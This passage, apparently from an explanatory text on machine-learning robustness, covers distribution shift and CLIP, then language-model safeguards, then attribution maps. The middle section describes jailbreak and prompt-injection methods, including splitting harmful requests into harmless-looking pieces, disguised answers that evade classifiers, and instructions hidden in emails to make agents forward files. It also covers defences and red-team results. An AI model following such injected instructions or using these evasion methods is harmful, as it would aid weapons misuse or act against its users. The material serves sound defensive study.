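Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the ordinary test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function *β* comes from a line fitted to many standard models, and gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy as *f*.

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues had published such a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

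A standard network called ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original test. The line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new one, and the network scored 67.0%. Its effective robustness is therefore 0.3 points, or practically nothing. (Taori and colleagues fitted their own line on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so their values differ slightly from ones calculated this way.)

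A method can raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted test set when a developer applies a method to a given model. On a test of whether predictions stay correct across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness, so on average they were less accurate on the shifted frames than the same kind of network without adversarial training.

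### Methods that were meant to help

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a technique intended to make them more robust. Most of these techniques gave little or no effective robustness on the seven natural shifts in the main study. Models that were robust to artificial changes were also not reliably robust to natural shifts. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

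The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were only one or two points, and one network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness. Other techniques helped on particular shifts. Taori and colleagues found that training with one combination of artificial image changes gave a gain of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. So the techniques could help with some shifts, but a developer could not count on them to help with other kinds.

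Another line of research, called domain generalisation, gives the training algorithm images from several sources, or domains, along with the source of each image. The model then has to work on a source it has never seen. A typical dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, with one of the four styles held back for the test. A method called CORAL adds a penalty when the average or spread of the network's internal activity differs between domains. This is meant to make the network rely on whatever the domains have in common.

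*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the images. It gave every method the same network designs and the same number of attempts at finding good settings, across seven datasets, and trained 45,900 networks in all. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and CORAL, the best specialised method, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point under any of the three ways of choosing settings that the paper tested.

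Ordinary training also beat the best results from earlier papers on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They suspect this was due to a larger network, stronger random alterations of the training images and careful tuning, and point out that the same changes might improve the specialised methods. They also doubt that some of the tests are reasonable, since someone who wants to classify cartoons can usually collect a few labelled cartoons.

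The WILDS results make that last doubt a weaker excuse. At the unseen hospital, ordinary training gave 70.3% accuracy, while CORAL reached 59.5% and two other specialised methods reached 64.2% and 68.4%. One of these two, which gives extra weight to the groups on which a model does worst, did help on another WILDS dataset, made up of online comments that mention different demographic groups. It raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. Those groups were already in the training data, so the method only had to correct the model's poor performance on them, which is easier than coping with a new hospital.

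### CLIP

The first large gain on several natural shifts came from *CLIP*, a model that OpenAI built for general use and introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. One network converts an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together and dissimilar when they do not. To classify a photograph, a user supplies the names of the possible classes, and CLIP picks the name whose list is closest to the image's. It can do this "zero-shot", meaning without training on labelled examples from the benchmark's training set.

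Used in this way, CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, no better than an ordinary ResNet-101, but 70.1% on ImageNetV2. Measured against the line from Recht and colleagues, its effective robustness is 5.7 points. On the seven natural shifts Taori and colleagues used, CLIP models reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

Much of the advantage disappeared when OpenAI's researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet by fitting a simple classifier to its internal activity:

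| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, predicted | ImageNetV2, measured | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% | +0.3 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 64.4% | 70.1% | +5.7 |
| CLIP, adapted to ImageNet | 85.4% | 74.6% | 75.9% | +1.3 |

The prediction in the last row extends the line slightly beyond the models used to fit it. The adapted model did better on both sets of photographs in the table, but it lost 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against random backgrounds. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a milder version of this effect, in which robustness falls but remains significant when developers continue training such models on ImageNet. Anyone who adapts a broad model to a narrow job should probably test it again on shifted data.

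### Where the gain came from

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, including its size, its use of captions and its training objective. To separate the effects of these differences, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one model on the images with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same images with class labels. The model trained with text stayed roughly on the line for standard models, whereas it should have risen above that line if learning from language made models robust.

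Fang and colleagues concluded that the gain in effective robustness came almost entirely from the more varied mixture of training images. The number of images was not the cause, since earlier experiments had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Captions helped only indirectly, by letting developers use web images without giving each one a consistent label.

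*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP does well because its training data contained the test images or near copies of them. When training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own images do were removed, performance did not fall significantly. But the kind of image in the training data still matters a great deal. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that adding a few renditions, such as drawings, to the training set improved accuracy on renditions more than adding many more natural photographs. The two findings are compatible if a model needs some drawings in its training data, but not drawings close to those in the test.

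This also fits CLIP's failures. It recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, fewer than a simple statistical model working directly on the pixels, and OpenAI's researchers found almost no similar images in its training data. They described CLIP as an attempt to get around poor generalisation by training on so much data that nothing would be unfamiliar, which they called a naive assumption. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models led on natural shifts but were no more robust than the corresponding ImageNet models on ImageNet-C.

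### Robustness research or a by-product?

The improvement was mostly a by-product of capability work. OpenAI wanted a vision model that could take on new tasks without new labels, and a varied training set helps with that whether or not robustness is a goal. The methods designed specifically for distribution shift had achieved much less.

Robustness researchers can still claim some credit, because they built the test sets that revealed the gain and a measure that showed it was more than higher ImageNet accuracy. Before CLIP appeared, Taori and colleagues had also identified varied data as the most promising approach. But even a thousand times more data had left large gaps, so they thought further progress would probably need new algorithms. CLIP did use a different training method, but Fang and colleagues attributed the gain to its training data.

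This route to robustness works only where developers can collect the right variety of data. The web has many drawings and holiday photographs, but far fewer slides from a particular hospital's microscope, and none from microscopes not yet built. The case for specialised methods is strongest for shifts of this kind, but the tumour results give little reason to think existing methods can handle them.

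### Current multimodal models

Models that take both images and text now do far more than choose among class names, and their training data is broader still. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that even models with strong scores on familiar data may perform much worse on medical images, charts or photographs in unusual light. The warning is general and does not include a measured drop for a particular hospital or road. The tumour results from WILDS cannot provide that measurement, because they come from much smaller networks trained only for that task. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a similar pattern in language models, which tolerate mild shifts but can fail abruptly on another language or highly specialised jargon.

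Testing has also become harder. ImageNet-C was designed for models trained on clean photographs, but a model trained on much of the web has probably already seen many foggy and blurred images. *LAION-C* (2025) is a newer benchmark meant for vision models trained on web-scale data. The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer, and *From Pixels to Prompts* notes that current benchmarks rarely vary the wording systematically. A model might therefore read an unusual scan correctly when a tester asks about it but incorrectly when a doctor words the question differently.

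## Safeguards of language models against deliberate misuse

A doctor may accidentally word a question in a way that confuses a model, but someone who wants its help with a weapon will reword the request on purpose and keep trying. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a user help that its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks put the request in a setting that makes it look legitimate, or disguise it so that the model does not treat it as harmful. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

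Researchers who attack image classifiers usually agree on a limit to how much each pixel value can change, such as 8/255 of its range. An attacker can send a language model any text, and a reply can be partly harmful, so robust accuracy has no exact counterpart for language models. Researchers instead count how many attempts succeed, or estimate the time and money an attacker needs.

### Layers of defence

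Developers first train the model to refuse harmful requests, which is one use of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many then add classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that check the user's messages and the main model's replies and can block either.

Developers can also ban the accounts of users who keep asking for harmful help, watch for attacks that circulate online, and pay people to report new ones. For agents, which are models that can act through tools such as a browser or a payment system, developers can limit what the tools allow. For example, an agent without access to a bank account cannot transfer money out of it, even if an attacker hides an instruction to do so in an email.

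Each of these layers can fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences of language models. Developers combine layers in the hope that an attack that gets past one layer will fail at the next.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

The AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published details of its classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained them from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The rules become training data in several steps:

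1. A model without refusal training writes questions that cover all the categories in the rules.
2. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in other forms.
4. A model invents further attacks, using descriptions of known jailbreak techniques.
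5. The team adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text and trains one classifier for users' messages and another for replies.

If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and repeat the process. After each token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes, the classifier for replies estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful. The system stops the reply if this estimate passes a threshold.

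Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. A weapon takes many steps to make, and a novice needs help with most of them. In a simple model from the paper, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten independent steps, the chance of getting every answer is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because a method that worked on the first question will probably work on the others.

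Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak for a prototype model guarded by a classifier. About 183 people tried, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports drew answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. One seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too restrictive to use as a product.

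The paper's more practical figures come from a later version of the classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. This version cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86%, for a model with refusal training alone, to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 of the 5,000 in the sample, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The bounty hunters never attacked this version, so the paper does not show that any one system both withstood thousands of hours of attack and refused few harmless requests.

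The 86% also depends heavily on the choice of attacks, because Sharma and colleagues had discarded attempts that failed even against a model without refusal training. On a random sample of messages from the bounty programme, the success rate was 14% with refusal training alone and 0.5% with both of the prototype's classifiers.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of weakness that further testing found in the older design. An attacker could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or get the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier which saw only the answer would not recognise it as harmful. Testers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours of work.

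The team's first remedy was a classifier that reads each reply together with the user's message. This roughly halved the number of serious attacks that testers found per attempt, but it cost 50% more to run. To save money, the team then put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. Suppose the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange. The small one costs about a third of a unit and passes on roughly a tenth of all exchanges, so the average cost is

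1/3 + 1/10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers inside the guarded model, like the cleaning robot's sum of darkness and wetness. The model already calculates those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, which reduces the average computation to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure.

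Training the probe was difficult because each example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with the same innocent sentences as a harmless one, so an ordinary loss function would push the probe towards an undecided score on those sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the loss at each token in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the probe's score at that token and a higher score means more likely harm. If *z* is −3 at one token and 2 at another, the second gets more than 99% of their combined weight. The probe is then penalised very little for rating the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

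The paper compares four designs. It counts an attack as high-risk if the attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Attempts by testers | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
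| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

If the older design adds 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, as the 2025 paper reports, the new one adds less than 1%. The improvement in refusal rate is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but they measured only 0.073% for the older design.

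The gain in robustness is uncertain too. Testers found one high-risk attack on the final system in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, the average would have been 1.7, so finding one is hardly evidence that the final system is stronger than the cascade. Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The bounty programme had not found one for the cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

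### Ten minutes and seven hours

Anthropic organised these tests of its own product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests systems from several companies. Its experts pose as attackers and measure how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak gets forbidden answers that are about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests involved biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse.

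This is roughly a 40-fold increase, but it comes from only two systems, which AISI keeps anonymous and does not present as successive models from one developer. AISI found that some very recent systems could still be broken with widely available basic jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. A system's safeguards could also be strong on one subject and weak on another. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, partly because some classifiers cover only a particular kind of misuse. Systems answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

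Models' capability was only weakly related to their resistance to attack. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition on agent security. The *R*² was 0.097, so a linear relationship with capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes differences in resistance mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences. By contrast, Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* that scores on the alignment benchmarks they examined rose largely with capability. When resistance to attack improves, better safeguards are therefore a more plausible explanation than general progress.

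The estimate is probably rough, however. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymised models. If these figures come from the same competition, the correlation is based on about 22 models. With so few, an *R*² near 0.1 is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

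### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures a model's resistance to jailbreaks in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) divided known jailbreaks into their components and recombined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They estimated how much it would cost an attacker to find a universal attack by random search.

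| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Newer models were not always safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects they found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

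The two models with zeros in the table may still be vulnerable, because Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks. They excluded methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, including AISI's automated technique. The prices also do not account for how many harmless requests each model refuses. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that weighs refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones, and includes a test with common jailbreak techniques.

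### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are much harder to protect. Users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifiers. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer cannot repair copies on other people's computers.

The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) describes a test of 134 models by Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation. All but two models gave information useful for an attack at least once. The share of requests that got a usable answer ranged from just under 2% to 16.9%, depending on the user's claimed purpose. All 13 models whose safeguards had been removed failed the test, and the researchers reported that removing them from leading models takes three days at most.

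Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI reported in October 2026 that this filtering worked for open-weight protein models without removing much else, but that users might undo it by training the model further.

### Prompt injection and agents

A successful prompt injection does more harm if the model can act. A chatbot that follows an instruction in an email might write a misleading summary, but an agent might forward the user's files.

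Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, studied a simpler case, in which the user is the attacker. They placed three secrets in a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot and had an automated attacker try to extract them, sending ten messages per round and learning from the replies. Defences that relied on the model included a rule never to reveal secrets and a ranking that put the developer's instructions above the user's. These defences leaked only in part in a 25-round test, but in longer tests each failed within 300 rounds when used alone.

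Deep and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on a model to protect itself, though their results are less one-sided. When they combined every defence except a filter on replies, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the instructions, but the scores were too low for any fragment to have included a secret.

The filter blocked any reply that contained text from the instructions. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or with the other defences. But the scoring counted only exact matches, which the filter blocks, so the perfect result was almost guaranteed. A reply that revealed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Most of the team also work for Swept AI, a company whose tools the paper recommends.

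The paper's evidence on agents is anecdotal. Deep and colleagues write that Swept AI has found agents in commercial use that will list their tools and demonstrate them after a single message, but give no count. A fixed filter would also be harder to write for an agent. A developer knows which password must never appear in a reply, but a payment the user wants can look identical to one an attacker wants. Spending limits and requests for confirmation would reduce the damage but also make the agent less useful.

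### Is a higher price a success?

None of these developers or testers claims that a safeguard is unbreakable. They disagree about how much it helps to make attacks slower and more expensive.

AISI argues that delay is valuable in itself. Building a system with a given level of capability gets cheaper over time, so a dangerous ability will eventually become available in systems with poor safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading systems postpone that moment, which gives governments and companies time to prepare, for example by using the same ability to find and repair weaknesses. But the delay may be short. In mid-2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

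Safeguards can also make a successful attack less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA under two attacks of the kind that had got past the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. A novice using these attacks would receive many wrong answers and might be unable to recognise them. But the large difference between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

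*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes the main argument for scepticism, which is that an attacker can switch to another model. A $14,000 cost to jailbreak one model provides little protection if a similar model can be jailbroken for $58. Once an attacker publishes a jailbreak, others can also use it without paying to find it, which is how AISI's expert could break a leading system in ten minutes. Developers can fix a published weakness in a model they host, but only after they notice it.

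The value of a higher price therefore depends on whether the well-defended model can do something dangerous that weakly defended ones cannot. FAR.AI's prices do not show this, because they measure how easily a model complies, not how much its answers would help an attacker. If the models are about equally useful to an attacker, further work on the strongest safeguards will achieve less than bringing the other companies up to the same standard. FAR.AI considers this feasible because the necessary methods are already public and in commercial use. These methods would not help with open-weight models, because users can remove them.

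## Explaining single predictions with attribution maps

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. For an image, the scores form a map that people can lay over the picture to see which areas mattered most. These maps are meant to supplement robustness tests, which can show that a classifier fails on slides from a new hospital but not which parts of a slide led to the wrong answer.

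### Gradients and grey squares

The simplest attribution map shows how the score for a class changes with each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) calculated this in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* and displayed the result as a saliency map. The calculation is almost the same as in an adversarial attack, but it uses the class score instead of the loss.

The cleaning robot shows how to read such scores. After one training step, its parameters were 0.32 for darkness and 0.46 for wetness, and the stained tile gave readings of 1 and 0.5. In a network this simple, the gradient of the output consists of the two parameters, so wetness scores higher. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives 0.32 for darkness and 0.23 for wetness, so darkness scores higher. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures how much a small change in a reading would alter the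 output, while the product measures how much of the output of 0.55 came from each reading.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined the middle layers of a network. The method keeps the activity of one part of a layer, sets the rest of the layer to zero and runs the network's operations roughly in reverse, back to the pixels. The resulting image shows what in the photograph caused the activity. Parts of the second layer responded to corners, and parts of the fourth to dogs' faces or birds' legs. One part of the fifth layer responded strongly to nine photographs that seemed to have little in common, and the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

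The pictures also helped them improve AlexNet. They saw that its first layer mostly detected very coarse and very fine patterns, with little in between, and that the second layer contained artefacts because the filters moved across the image in large steps. Smaller filters and steps made the network more accurate.

In a separate test, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded how the network's prediction changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the prediction changed to "tennis ball". Their paper had more than twice as many citations as any other in the groups of interpretability research that Toner and Acharya identified.

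### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, developed a method called LIME that works with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of pieces removed.
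3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how similar it is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few pieces that predicts the classifier's answers as closely as possible, especially for copies with a high weight.

The weights in the final sum are the explanation. They describe the classifier only near this one input and only in terms of the chosen pieces. For example, weights on image patches can't explain why a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", because no single patch is responsible. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on simple classifiers that used at most ten known words for any text, and it recovered more than 90% of those words.

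LIME's similarity weights are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which replaces that judgement with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a lender's model predicts whether an applicant will repay, using income (A) and years in the current job (B). Its output is 0.5 with neither input, 0.7 with A alone, 0.6 with B alone and 0.9 with both. The contribution of each input depends on which one comes first:

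| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 0.4, the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9. For *M* inputs the general formula is

φ*ᵢ* = sum over *S* of { [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ] }

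where *S* runs over all combinations of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the output when the model has only those inputs.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores for its inputs, only Shapley values have these three properties. The scores account exactly for the output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present.

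The proof does not define what it means for an input to be missing, and most models need a value for every input. SHAP therefore averages the model's output over values that the missing inputs might take. In practice it often treats the inputs as independent, so the average can include impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The number of input combinations doubles with each added input and exceeds a billion at 30 inputs, so software usually estimates SHAP values from a sample of combinations.

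### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

An attribution map can look convincing, for example by highlighting the bird in a photograph, without reflecting anything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing a new map at each stage with the original. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change a great deal.

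| Method | How it makes the map | After randomising the network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the class score per change in each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Gradient at the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Guided BackProp | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided BackProp | Almost no change |
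| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel value | Object still visible, but signs scrambled |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients averaged between a blank image and the real one, times the difference | Object still visible, but signs scrambled |

The last two methods keep the outline of the object because the image is part of the calculation. A black background pixel has the value 0, so its product with the gradient is 0 whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The maps from Guided BackProp and Integrated Gradients changed, but a person could still have taken them for sensible explanations. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to those from some of the methods.

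*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) agrees that nobody should use a method whose output does not depend on the model, but argues that the choice of task can distort the test. It used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On this task, Guided BackProp passed the test as well as the plain gradient did, and its maps highlighted the object each network had to name. The original failures are therefore a reason to suspect Guided BackProp, but they do not prove that it is useless for every task.

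Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence that a map is correct. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on its own maps, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But the test shows only that the maps depend on the model's parameters, and a map could depend on them and still highlight the wrong pixels.

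### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can tell from attribution scores how a model would respond if an input changed. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

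Suppose a loan model whose only input is income gives an approval probability of 0.6 to an applicant who earns $50,000, and also 0.6 at a baseline income of $30,000. Completeness then requires the income score to be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The model might ignore income. Its output might instead dip to 0.4 at $40,000 and be rising steeply at $50,000, or peak at 0.8 at $40,000 and be falling at $50,000. The score is 0 in all three cases, so the applicant cannot use it to learn whether a pay rise would help.

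The general result needs two assumptions. The baseline has to include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, as $30,000 does if the question is about a raise of $2,000. The class of possible models also has to be rich enough to include functions that bend in this way, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Under these assumptions, any test that relies only on the scores satisfies

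sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

In a test of whether a model responds to an input, sensitivity is the probability of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding none when there isn't. Each is calculated for the model on which the test does worst. A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, which add up to 1, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

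A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero score does not imply that the model ignores the input, though both readings are common. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. Without further assumptions, that conclusion is not guaranteed to be more reliable than a guess.

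The theorem does not apply to linear models, and the plain gradient still gives the right answer for small enough changes. It is also a worst-case result, so trained networks might behave better than it implies. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image test was rather harsh because it scored the methods on individual pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a map.

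They recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then testing the model directly. For example, a user can check whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray by altering the watermark many times and watching the output. They calculate that, for ten pixels and a model whose output changes smoothly, about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of inputs together. It proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that grouped scores can avoid the problem.

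### Clinicians and a biased model

Even a correct explanation helps only if people act on it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Of the participants, 226 saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

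Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. Predictions from a biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In principle, clinicians could have recognized the fault from these details. Clinicians might be more careful with real patients than with written cases, but they would also have less time to study an attribution map.

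A larger series of experiments supports the same conclusion, although it did not involve attribution maps. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues showed 3,800 people predictions from models that were identical except in how much of their workings people could see. Seeing inside a simple model helped people predict its output but made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because there was too much information to take in. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch how a model's predictions and explanations changed. The explanations did not help them predict the model's answers to new texts, even when the model was linear.

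Explanations do help some doctors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, they raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with plain AI support to 82.7%, though 20 did worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding maps made from averaged gradients raised it to 88.5%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of its total, as having a low risk of bias. One of these was a survey in which 97 clinicians gave GradCAM explanations high marks for clarity and trust. Such ratings are poor evidence that clinicians make better decisions, and given the trial with biased models, trust in a convincing map could even be a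 reason for concern.

### Finding the wrong cue

Defenders of attribution methods reply that the methods' main use is debugging. A developer looking for faults has more time and technical knowledge than a clinician, and can follow up a suspicious score with other tests.

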